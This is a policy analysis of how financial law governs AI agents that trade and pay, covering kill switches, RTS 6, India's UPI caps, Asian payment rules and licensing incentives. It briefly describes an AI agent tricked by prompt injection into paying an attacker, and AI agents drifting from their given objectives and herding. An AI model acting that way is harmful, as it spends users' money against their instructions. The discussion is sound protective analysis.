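The case also shows that a firm can document its compliance without meeting the rule. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required a different certification. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without considering whether similar errors could happen elsewhere.

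The legal analysis was fairly simple because Knight had a duty to maintain controls. The SEC did not need to find that anyone at Knight foresaw the faulty trades, and arguing that the program had acted unpredictably would not have helped Knight. In *Quoine v B2C2*, by contrast, the judges had to reconstruct what a programmer knew when he wrote his software.

### European and British rules

The European Union's MiFID II directive has applied since January 2018. Article 17 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, suitable limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. It also bans firms from giving clients direct electronic access to an exchange without similar controls. The European Commission's 2016 technical standard, RTS 6, supplies the details, and the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

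| Control | American Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No specific test | Tests away from the live market, then approval by a designated person |
| Price and size limits | Broker rejects orders outside its limits | Same, plus limits on messages and repeated executions |
| Kill switch | Not expressly required | Firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
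| Records | Written description of the controls | Each material software change, and every order if the firm is a high-frequency trader |
| Annual review | Review and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and stress tests, with approval by senior management |

RTS 6 would have addressed Knight's problem more directly. It requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also record who made each software change, who approved it and when. It must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

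Neither Article 17 nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but in February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how they apply to it in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. A firm whose software decides the price, timing or size of an order is engaged in algorithmic trading even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Under payment law, by contrast, a user's approval of the total at checkout is usually enough to establish consent.

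ESMA says that retraining a machine learning model may call for new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. For an AI agent, that expectation is about as hard to meet as the American duty to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan.

According to the briefing, a firm that buys an algorithm from an outside company also remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If one company's algorithm generates orders and another company executes them, but only one of the two is a licensed investment firm, ESMA holds the licensed firm responsible. A European brokerage that executed orders from an unlicensed company's AI agent would therefore have trouble arguing that the other company was responsible for complying with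 RTS 6. This doesn't settle whether anyone owes the customer suitable advice.

British rules have changed little. The PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading* section, which applies to banks and the largest investment firms, still followed Article 17 in August 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed trading firms' controls in August 2025 but introduced no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that some firms had no formal procedure for deploying algorithms and that their simulations often lacked sophistication. These were rather basic failings, given that a deployment error had nearly destroyed Knight thirteen years earlier.

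### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell shares gradually over the day. Before the trader canceled the order, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, and the main Swedish share index briefly fell by about 8 percent.

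In May 2024 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27.8 million. The German regulator, BaFin, fined it almost €13 million the following month.

The algorithm worked as designed, and a person had approved the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole order. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to approve an AI agent's purchases, because a shopper in a hurry is unlikely to read warnings more carefully than a professional trader.

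After the incident, ESMA and national regulators reviewed such controls across the Union. ESMA's briefing now distinguishes a soft block, which warns the trader, from a hard block, which the trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not be able to get around them by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits the order. A $400 limit on each purchase by an AI agent would not meet that expectation, since the agent could make five purchases of $380.

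### Registering developers and inspecting code

American regulators have also set rules for the people who write trading algorithms. A 2016 notice listed on FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page announced that the SEC had approved a registration requirement for people who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. Since January 2017, the person primarily responsible for this work at a brokerage and anyone who supervises it day to day have had to register as securities traders and pass an exam. Junior programmers generally don't have to.

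Registration gives FINRA a named person to question and, if necessary, bar from the industry. But the exam mainly tests knowledge of trading rules, so a programmer who passes it could still forget to update a server. The requirement also covers only people who work for FINRA's member firms, so engineers at a company that supplies an AI agent to a brokerage's customers would not have to register unless the company itself had to register as a broker.

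The CFTC considered a more ambitious approach for futures. Its Regulation AT, proposed in November 2015, would have required risk controls at trading firms, the firms that clear their trades, and exchanges. Some high-speed traders would have had to register for the first time and to keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect without a subpoena.

Traders objected strongly to the last requirement because their code was their most valuable secret and a government database could leak. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 but could not overcome the opposition, and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.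 The CFTC does not appear to have revived the proposed code repository since.

The principles let each exchange choose controls that fit its market, but they put no new duties on the firms that write the algorithms. Source code would also be less useful to an investigator in a case involving an AI agent. An engineer could have found the fault in Knight's router by reading the code, but an AI model is made up of billions of numbers, and nobody could find the decision to pay $1,900 for tickets by reading them.

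### India's rules for retail algorithms

Most of these rules assume that a professional firm runs the algorithm. India has gone further in regulating programs that ordinary investors use through their brokers, which makes its rules the closest precedent for consumer AI agents. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set them out in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). More detailed standards followed in May, according to *Retail Algo Trading Gets Safer, SEBI Sets New Guidelines* (Yadav, 2025). SEBI planned to apply the rules from August 2025 but postponed them twice, partly because most brokers needed more time to change their systems. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026, under a SEBI circular (2025).

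Suppose an investor in Mumbai subscribes to an AI agent that chooses shares and orders them through the investor's broker. An exchange must first approve the agent's provider, and the broker must also investigate the provider. The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for any later change to it. The agent connects through its own key from a fixed internet address, and every order carries an identifier from the exchange. If the agent malfunctions, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier without stopping the investor's other trades.

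SEBI has also settled by rule whose legal agent the provider is, a question that American courts have yet to resolve for shopping assistants. A provider that uses a broker's connection is the broker's legal agent. The broker alone must handle investors' complaints, so investors can complain to a licensed company even though SEBI does not regulate the provider directly. The drawback is that the provider is not the investor's legal agent. It may share in the brokerage fees, which rise with the number of trades, although the broker must disclose all charges and prevent conflicts of interest.

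SEBI has stricter rules for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. An AI agent built on a large language model almost certainly fits that description. The provider of a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report. These rules work reasonably well for a fixed strategy that a company revises once a year, but AI companies update their models far more often. An AI agent may also devise a different strategy for each user, in which case it is unclear what the provider should register.

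Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a certain speed, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders a second. They may share a registered algorithm with close family but not with other investors. The speed threshold makes sense for programs that could flood an exchange with orders, but a homemade AI agent that makes one very bad trade a day would be far below it and would not have to be registered.

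These rules have applied to every broker for only eight months, so it is too early to say whether they reduce losses.

### Where payments differ from trading

The trading rules work partly because every order has to pass through a member of the exchange, so a regulator can cover every algorithm that trades through them by putting a duty on a few hundred members. Payments by AI agents can go through thousands of banks and card issuers, through a provider's own ledger, or through a self-custodied wallet with no company to check them. Card networks come closest to exchanges, because their members have to follow common rules and a token can identify the AI agent that is paying.

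Exchange orders are also easy to check. Each one specifies a security, a quantity and usually a price, which the broker can compare with the last trade. A payment order contains an amount and a payee but often not what the user is buying. Even if the bank knew that the $1,900 was for two concert seats, it would have no official market price to compare that with. A bank could easily detect an AI agent that placed the same $380 order 50 times, which is roughly how Knight's router failed, but it could not tell that one ordinary-looking purchase was a bad choice unless it knew the user's instructions.

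Exchanges can halt trading or cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, and the European Commission's 2016 *Regulatory technical standards specifying organisational requirements of trading venues* makes them responsible for their own resilience and capacity. Even so, exchanges canceled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and a kill switch works only on unfilled orders. An instant bank transfer or stablecoin payment leaves almost no time to cancel. Halting payments would also do more harm than halting trades, because an investor can usually wait 15 minutes to buy shares, while a shopper at a supermarket checkout needs to pay at once.

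Testing is also harder, because an AI agent may buy the right tickets in 99 tests and the wrong ones in the hundredth. The incentives differ too, since Knight lost its own money, while the provider of a shopping assistant mostly risks its users' money.

### When many AI agents react together

Limits on individual firms do not prevent a crash in which every firm stays within its limits but they all sell at once. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England discussed this danger in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on June 30, 2026. Breeden (2026) said that AI agents that respond similarly to the same events could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. Regulators would then have to ask whether each firm uses its models properly and also whether anyone can observe and contain the behavior of the whole system.

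The Bank, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are putting AI agents into a simulated market to find out which features cause them to herd. Breeden suggested that such work could help show whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) describes these as measures under consideration, which makes them sound closer to adoption than Breeden's speech does.

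The danger still seems some way off. Seers cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used AI agents, but Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Existing circuit breakers would also respond to a crash caused by AI agents, because the size of the price drop triggers them, whoever is selling. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to recognize their orders at every firm. India's identifiers offer one model, though they don't distinguish AI from other algorithms.

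On payments, Breeden was more concerned with how users give consent and who is liable for mistakes, and doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an AI agent does. But herding could affect payments too. If thousands of AI agents read the same alarming report about a bank and moved their users' money within minutes, the bank could run out of cash even if every transfer was authorized and within its limit. A sudden halt to withdrawals might frighten customers who had not yet tried to move their money.

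## How Asian jurisdictions treat payments by AI agents

India's national payment system sets spending limits for software. Under one scheme for delegating payments to software, an AI agent can spend at most ₹5,000 (about $53) at a time without new approval from the user. China also caps payments that the payer has not fully authenticated. Singapore and Hong Kong rely more on licensed firms' own controls and on rules about who bears a loss.

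### Which companies need a license

| | Main statute | Who needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| India | Payment and Settlement Systems Act 2007 | Companies that run payment systems, issue wallets or collect payments for merchants |
| China | State Council regulations on non-bank payment institutions (2023) | Non-banks that run stored-value accounts or process payments |
| Singapore | Payment Services Act 2019 | Providers of any of seven services, including issuing accounts, transferring money and issuing electronic money |
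| Hong Kong | Payment Systems and Stored Value Facilities Ordinance, and Stablecoins Ordinance (2025) | Issuers of general-purpose stored value and of stablecoins |

In all four places, a provider would generally need a license if users left money with it for an AI agent to spend at many shops. Capital requirements vary widely. China requires at least ¥100 million (about $14 million) of registered capital, while the European Union requires €350,000 for an electronic money institution.

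The jurisdictions differ more in how they treat a provider that never holds the money. Singapore's act excludes companies that only give technical support and never possess the funds. Hong Kong has no counterpart to the European license for payment initiation. In China, a licensed payment company may not outsource core functions that affect the safety of money, so an AI company would probably have to leave the payment itself to a firm such as Alipay.

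In India, an app that sends payment orders through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the national system for instant bank transfers, works with a partner bank. It also needs approval from the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI under the central bank's supervision. The app's provider may not need its own license, but NPCI can attach conditions to the app's connection to UPI.

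### India's limits on standing permission

A UPI user normally approves each payment with a PIN. There are three ways to give permission in advance, each with its own cap.

| | Most an AI agent could spend without fresh approval | Who can receive the money | How long permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring mandate | ₹15,000 per payment, or ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills | The merchant in the mandate | Until the mandate expires or the user withdraws it |
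| UPI Circle | ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month | Merchants in India | Until the user removes the software, or after six months without use |
| UPI Reserve Pay | ₹10,000 in total | One merchant | Up to 90 days |

The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) sets the rules for recurring mandates on cards, wallets and UPI but does not mention AI. The user authenticates once to register the mandate and can set a maximum for each payment. At least 24 hours before each charge, the card issuer or bank must tell the user the merchant's name and the amount, and the user can refuse. Other limits that the user has set do not apply to these payments, so someone with a general ₹2,000 limit on their card has to set it again in the mandate for it to apply. An AI agent that restocks a kitchen from one shop every month could work within these rules, but the 24-hour notice would be too slow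 for one that has to buy concert tickets before they sell out.

UPI Circle is more flexible. NPCI launched it in 2024 to let account holders authorise another person, such as a relative, to make payments from their account. In October 2025 it extended the scheme to connected devices and software, including AI-based software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) describes the procedure. The user's payment app displays the software and asks the user to approve it with two-factor authentication. If two devices are involved, they must be near each other when the user links them. For the first 24 hours, the software can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total. Before each debit, the user's bank must check the identity of the device and the user.

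These limits apply outside the AI agent, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions cannot raise them. They also reduce what an attacker could gain through prompt injection, because the agent can pay only merchants in India. But a user can link up to five devices or programs, which would raise the theoretical maximum to ₹75,000 a month.

With Reserve Pay, the user enters a PIN once to set aside money for one merchant, which can then charge several purchases against it. *UPI Reserve Pay*, from the payments company Razorpay, includes ChatGPT and Gemini among its examples. Sources conflict on whether the user can cancel this permission without the merchant. *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from Pine Labs, another payments company, tells merchants that customers cannot cancel in their payment app and have to ask the merchant. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index, summarizes NPCI's own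 circular as leaving that control with the customer. If Pine Labs is right, a user who no longer trusts an AI agent needs the merchant's cooperation to cancel the permission.

None of these routes would work for the ticket buyer. At current exchange rates, the $1,900 purchase is about ₹180,000, far above every cap. The $400 purchase that the user wanted, about ₹38,000, is also too large. India's limits prevent the overspend by confining unattended AI agents to small purchases such as groceries and taxi rides.

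### A national protocol on hold

NPCI has been developing a broader system, the Unified Agentic Protocol, which would register AI agents, verify them and record what each may do. Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and that the ₹10,000 limit could change. AI agents would probably start by buying groceries. Later they might place orders during sales or buy an investment when its price reaches a set level.

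NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on September 10, 2026, but told the industry the evening before that the launch was on hold. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), the protocol needs clearance from the Reserve Bank, and NPCI expected to spend several months on user protection and on liability for AI agents that "go rogue" before asking for clearance again. Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026) reports that executives from Amazon Pay, Visa and the payments company Juspay were still calling for clear liability rules at a conference in late October.

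The existing schemes may not be widely available to AI agents either. NPCI allows only devices and software it has approved, and Khaitan & Co and the lawyer Namrata Dubey found that it had not said which ones qualify. NPCI also planned to start with a limited group of users.

### Who bears the loss in India

Dubey writes in *UPI on Internet of Things* that liability under UPI Circle stays with the account holder, and expects disputes about whether a payment went beyond the user's permission. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend at most ₹2,000 on groceries and the agent tries to spend ₹4,500. If the user set the limit in the payment app, the payment should fail. If the limit exists only in the chat, the system accepts the payment because it is below the system's own ₹5,000 limit.

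New Reserve Bank rules on fraud could give the user an argument for a refund. They apply to payments from January 1, 2027, and the Reserve Bank issued parallel versions for seven types of bank. The version for regional rural banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) requires the bank to prove that the customer is liable. It also covers a "third-party breach", a failure by someone other than the bank or the customer, such as a payment app or processor. The customer gets a full refund if they report the unauthorized payment within five days.

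The list of third parties is open-ended, so a user could argue that it includes a faulty AI agent. The bank would answer that the user authorized the software and that the rules cover fraud, not poor purchasing decisions. The bank's argument seems stronger for the groceries, because nobody deceived the user or stole anything. The user has a much better case if an attacker hijacked the AI agent through a weakness in the provider's software.

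A user who gave the AI agent a PIN is in a weaker position. The rules treat providing credentials "to another person, whether intentionally or otherwise" as negligence. As with the American rule on furnished access devices, it is unclear whether this covers giving them to an agent, because software is not a person but the company behind it is. UPI Circle avoids the problem because the user never has to share the PIN.

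An Indian compensation scheme lets even negligent victims of fraud recover part of their losses. An individual who loses up to ₹50,000 can claim 85 percent of the loss, up to ₹25,000, once in a lifetime. If a hijacked AI agent sent ₹5,000 to a fraudulent merchant in India and the bank found the user negligent, the user would receive ₹4,250, of which the Reserve Bank would pay ₹3,250 and the user's bank and the merchant's bank ₹500 each. The user must report the fraud to the bank and the national cybercrime service within five days, and the scheme covers only losses during its first year. The scheme resembles British reimbursement for push payment fraud, except that the central bank pays most of the cost, which gives commercial banks less reason to prevent the fraud.

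The Reserve Bank has acknowledged that AI agents raise harder questions than these rules address. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports a speech by Swaminathan J., a deputy governor, that the bank published on December 7. Swaminathan asked whether a customer who has an AI assistant analyze their spending has also authorized it to buy things or move money. He also asked how a bank could recognize when an AI agent uses genuine credentials to do something the customer never intended. He wanted banks to set and enforce limits on what each AI agent may do, and to give customers a way to restrict or revoke its authority.

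### China ties the cap to authentication

Chinese central bank rules that took effect in 2016 set spending limits based on how a payer proves their identity. A payment company such as Alipay can let a user spend up to ¥5,000 a day from their account balance after checking two factors, or up to ¥1,000 (about $140) after checking fewer. The limit can be higher if one of the two factors is a digital certificate or electronic signature. A company that checks fewer than two factors must promise to cover all resulting "risk losses" unconditionally.

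An AI agent that pays without a new password or fingerprint check would most naturally fall under the ¥1,000 limit, which would block both the $1,900 and the $400 purchases. The rule gives the payment company a reason to be careful, because the company bears more of the risk when it asks the user for less proof. But the drafters were thinking mainly of theft and fraud, so it is unclear whether an AI agent's poor choice of tickets counts as a "risk loss".

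Different limits apply when the money comes from a linked bank account. The bank generally has to verify each payment itself, except for payments of ¥200 or less and regular payments to a fixed payee, such as electricity bills. The highest-rated payment companies can agree on other arrangements with banks. China's E-Commerce Law adds a general rule that the payment provider bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless it proves that the user was at fault. Under the same law, a contract made by an automated system binds the party that uses the system, so the ticket buyer would probably still owe the seller the full price.

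Alipay introduced its AI Pay service in September 2025. An early version let Luckin Coffee customers order by talking to an AI agent in the chain's app and pay without leaving the conversation. This raises few new questions about consent if the customer confirms each order, but an agent that orders coffee every morning without asking is a harder case.

China could also set limits for AI agents centrally. Online payments between payment companies and banks must go through a licensed clearing house, in practice either UnionPay, the national card network, or NetsUnion, which the central bank helped to create. If these two required an identifier for each AI agent, they could cap the agent's payments whichever app the user had chosen. The cap would not cover payments between two Alipay accounts, because Alipay can settle those on its own ledger.

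### Singapore relies on the financial firm

In Singapore, a personal electronic wallet from one of the larger payment companies can hold at most S$20,000 and send at most S$100,000 a year. Both limits are far too high to stop an AI agent from overspending on tickets. Payments that the user does not approve individually are usually made under a standing mandate that lets a named business debit a bank account, so the terms with the bank largely determine what the user has agreed to.

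The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has guidelines on who bears the loss from an unauthorized payment, which is one started without the account user's knowledge and consent. If a third party causes a loss of S$1,000 or less, users who followed the security rules bear none of it. Those rules include not revealing a password to anyone else, so giving an AI agent a login is risky. Users whose recklessness was the main cause of a loss bear all of it. The guidelines do not specify whether a user who gave an AI agent a $400 limit has consented if it spends $1,900.

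MAS has been more specific about the AI that financial firms use. It issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on October 7, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents. Its timeline shows the expectations on oversight and risk management taking effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. The expectations in the consultation version included oversight by the board and senior management, according to Fintech News Singapore.

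In July, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies also published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. It would check an AI agent's actions, including payments, before the agent carries them out (MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms*, 2026). It is meant to keep AI agents within mandates that the financial institution has set, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. If a bank supplied the ticket buyer's AI agent, such a check could compare the $1,900 order with the $400 limit and stop the order. But the framework is an industry white paper rather than a rule, and firms still have to test it.

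The guidelines also would not directly bind a software company that is not a financial institution. Such a company could look to a separate framework for AI agents from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Linklaters' *Asia Fintech Payments Regulatory Bulletin February 2026* (2026) describes that framework as guidance for businesses in general.

### Hong Kong holds banks to their existing duties

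In Hong Kong, customers can authorize direct debits through the Faster Payment System and set a maximum amount. The banking industry's code of practice protects them from most losses on unauthorized payments unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If a credit card is lost or stolen, a customer who was honest and reasonably careful bears at most HK$500 of the losses that occur before they report it. A bank could argue that giving a password to an AI agent was grossly negligent, and the customer could respond that an advertised shopping feature had prompted them for it.

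Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance, in force since August 2025, requires issuers to back their tokens fully and redeem them at face value. It regulates issuers and those who offer stablecoins to the public, but not an AI agent that spends them from its own wallet. The user would bear any loss from the agent's spending, as in other jurisdictions.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has discussed AI agents mainly as tools for banks. A circular from the HKMA (2026) announced a June workshop on using AI agents against financial crime. In March, it joined three other regulators in expanding a testing program for generative AI, and wrote to stored-value companies as well as banks about the expansion (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026). Raymond Chan, the official responsible for enforcement, said the HKMA would never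 accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). His position clearly covers a bank's own AI agent, but leaves open who pays when an outside agent overspends a customer's money.

The HKMA has also consulted the industry on how to handle losses when a fraudster persuades a customer to authorize a payment, according to Coinlive. A scheme for handling these losses could help users of hijacked AI agents if it treated deceiving the agent as deceiving the customer.

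### What a national payment system makes possible

India can impose one cap on every bank and app because they all use UPI. A ₹6,000 payment under UPI Circle exceeds the cap and fails, so India doesn't first have to decide whether an AI agent is a legal agent or what the user consented to. In Singapore and Hong Kong, as in the United States, a user's protection depends more on which company supplied the AI agent, how the agent pays and whether a private protocol such as AP2 records the spending limit.

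But public control of a payment system does not automatically lead to such limits. The HKMA partly owns the company that runs Hong Kong's Faster Payment System, so it is also well placed to introduce a cap for software. A user could still get around a cap on one system by giving the AI agent a card or a stablecoin wallet. India has made this harder for cards by requiring two-factor authentication for most domestic digital payments.

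Central control can also be slow. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) notes that leading payment companies had already launched frameworks for AI agents in the United States, Europe, Singapore and Australia. Those companies can set different limits for different users and products, while NPCI has to wait for the Reserve Bank before launching its protocol. The delay may be worthwhile because a badly chosen rule would affect every bank and app on the network at once.

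## Whether the legal category decides the safety duties

A provider's legal category decides most of its financial duties, but few of those duties concern whether its AI agent does what the user asked. A payment institution has to check who is paying, keep records and refund unauthorized payments, but it does not have to show that its AI agent will obey a user's $400 limit. Trading firms have the strictest duties to test and control their software, though those rules mainly protect the market.

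### The duties in five legal categories

The table lists each category's main duties under financial law to prevent, limit, stop, record or compensate for harmful actions by an AI agent. It leaves out laws that apply to every business. "Empty" means the financial rules for that category contain no specific duty.

| Legal category | Prevent | Limit | Stop | Record | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
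| Unlicensed software vendor | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Money transmitter (United States) | FinCEN's anti-money-laundering program, and data security under the Safeguards Rule | Empty | Regulation E's 30-minute right to cancel transfers abroad | FinCEN's records of transfers of $3,000 or more | Bond and safe assets under state law |
| Payment institution (second Payment Services Directive and British equivalent) | Strong customer authentication | Empty | Block on a card or login after a report of misuse | Records for five years | Refund of unauthorized payments |
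| Investment adviser (Investment Advisers Act) | Duty of care | Advice must fit the client's objectives | Empty | Records for five years, including orders | Return of advisory fees |
| Trading firm (RTS 6) | Tests before use | Price and size limits | Kill switch | Records of software changes | Empty |

Nine of the 25 cells are empty. Eleven of the other 16 contain rules that protect money, identity checks or records. The remaining five cover the adviser's duties to give careful and suitable advice, and the trading firm's tests, limits and kill switch. The European Union's planned Payment Services Regulation would fill one more cell by letting users set a maximum for each payment method.

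The money transmitter's duties would do little for the ticket buyer. An anti-money-laundering program is meant to detect criminals, and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) Safeguards Rule protects customers' information. FinCEN requires the transmitter to record transfers of $3,000 or more and report suspicious ones of $2,000 or more, so a $1,900 purchase falls below both thresholds. The right to cancel covers only consumers' transfers to other countries, and it ends once the recipient has the money. The bond pays customers if the company fails to pass on their money, but it doesn't cover bad choices by the company's AI agent.

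A duty to compensate can still improve safety indirectly. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 purchases and overspends by $1,500 on 2 percent of them. A company that had to refund every overspend would lose $300,000, so it would save money if a complete fix cost less than that. But under European payment law, the user's bank usually pays the refund first, and the bank cannot retrain the agent. It can only refuse the agent's payments or try to recover the money from the provider.

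### Whether anyone has to test the AI agent

No financial rule in these five categories expressly requires a company to test whether an AI agent follows a user's instructions or resists manipulation. RTS 6 comes closest, because it requires a trading firm to test that its algorithm does not behave in an unintended way. However, these tests check whether the algorithm behaves as the firm intended and whether it could disrupt the market, so a firm could pass them with an AI agent that ignores a customer's request to avoid technology stocks.

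The Safeguards Rule requires most of the larger companies it covers to test their systems by attacking them once a year and to scan for weaknesses every six months, unless they monitor continuously. A thorough test would include prompt injection. But the rule protects customers' information, so it may not cover an attack that persuades an AI agent to overpay without revealing any. The rule could apply to some unlicensed vendors, because its definition of a financial institution includes a "finder" that brings buyers and sellers together. However, that definition assumes the buyer and seller negotiate the deal themselves, which isn't the case when an AI agent negotiates for one of them.

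British regulators ask for more, though in general terms. Albu reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects licensed firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks this creates and which controls they need in real time and under stress. A firm could hardly show this without testing, but the FCA has published no pass mark. If an AI agent obeys its spending limit in 970 of 1,000 trial purchases, the firm has no FCA figure for judging whether 30 failures are too many.

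The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to back those disclaimers with operational safeguards. Disclaimers are easy to write, so the value of this expectation depends on how seriously the FCA takes the safeguards.

### When a safety control brings a license

American law may give providers a reason to leave out some safety controls. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick, explains that a provider may need money transmission licenses if it can override payments or pause those its own software flags as risky, even if it designed these controls to prevent fraud.

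Suppose two companies sell the same AI agent for stablecoin payments, and a web page tricks the agent into trying to send $1,900 to an attacker. The first company holds a key that every payment needs, so it can block the payment when it notices that the address is unfamiliar. The second company has no key, so it can see the payment but can't block it. The first company has the safer product, but it is also the one that may need licenses in dozens of states.

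British regulators are encouraging controls of this kind. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants AI agents to have clear limits. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* describes the kill switches Sarah Breeden discussed as a way for firms to halt AI-driven activity when problems emerge. An American provider that followed this advice might strengthen the case that it controls its users' money.

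A provider can program its AI agent to refuse any purchase above $400, or to ask the user first, without controlling the user's money. The licensing risk begins when the provider can block a payment that the user has already authorized, or when the money cannot move without the provider's key. But a refusal built into the agent may fail if an attacker takes the agent over, which is when a separate block is most useful.

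Providers plausibly have an incentive to remove safeguards to avoid needing a license, but there is little evidence yet that they have done so. Klungness and colleagues name no company that has, and they consider it unclear how federal and state authorities will treat these products.

It also depends on which activities each country regulates. In Europe and Britain, placing bank orders for users already requires a license, so adding a pause should not create a new requirement. Britain's coming test for cryptocurrency custody also favors a company that can only refuse a transfer. The American problem therefore comes mostly from treating the power to prevent a payment as a form of control.

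Investment law creates a similar incentive. If a brokerage reviewed the choices of a customer's AI agent and suggested better ones, it might take on the duty under Regulation Best Interest that it avoids by only carrying out orders. This may be one reason Robinhood so emphatically disclaims supervising customers' AI agents.

### How far exemptions and built-in limits help

Providers can keep some controls without a license. FinCEN's guidance on shared keys leaves room for a limited role but covers only federal registration. To avoid the broader state test for control, a provider could pause a suspicious payment for 24 hours and then let it through unless the user objected. The pause gives most users time to react, but not a user who is on a long flight or doesn't read the alert.

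A provider can also leave the money and the legal responsibility with a bank, which can stop payments without a new license. But the provider would need a willing bank, and several large American banks are restricting AI agents.

Legislators could also write a new exemption for companies that can only refuse or delay payments for safety reasons. Unlike the safe harbors that the National Consumer Law Center opposes, this exemption would leave the company liable for its mistakes. It would need a time limit, or a company with no capital or bond could hold up its users' money for months. Each state would have to adopt the exemption.

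Limits in a payment protocol or a wallet's code avoid more of the licensing problem, because no company has to exercise control after the user sets them. Klungness and colleagues note that developers can cap the amount and pace of cryptocurrency payments in this way. But a fixed cap doesn't stop fraudulent payments that stay within it. If a wallet allows $400 a day and an attacker hijacks the AI agent at the start of the user's five-day vacation, the attacker could take $2,000. A provider able to pause the wallet after the first theft might have kept the loss to $400. But if the provider can rewrite the wallet's code to add such a pause later, it may have control again.

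Providers therefore have little excuse for leaving out spending caps, but the power to pause payments in an emergency is much harder to keep without a license.

### Duties that apply without a financial license

Consumer law supplies some of the missing duties. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate its customers and pay a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £1 billion, far more than a payment license costs.

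That guidance is mainly for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain on November 24, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law covers such products too. Providers must give customers clear information, include all key information, and offer fair terms. A provider would be taking a considerable risk if it advertised an AI agent that "never exceeds your budget".

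The Consumer Rights Act 2015 also requires British businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and businesses cannot exclude this duty in their terms. The ticket buyer could use it to claim the extra $1,500 from the provider, but would have to show that the provider was careless, not just that the AI agent made a mistake. In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by almost any company, but consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act.

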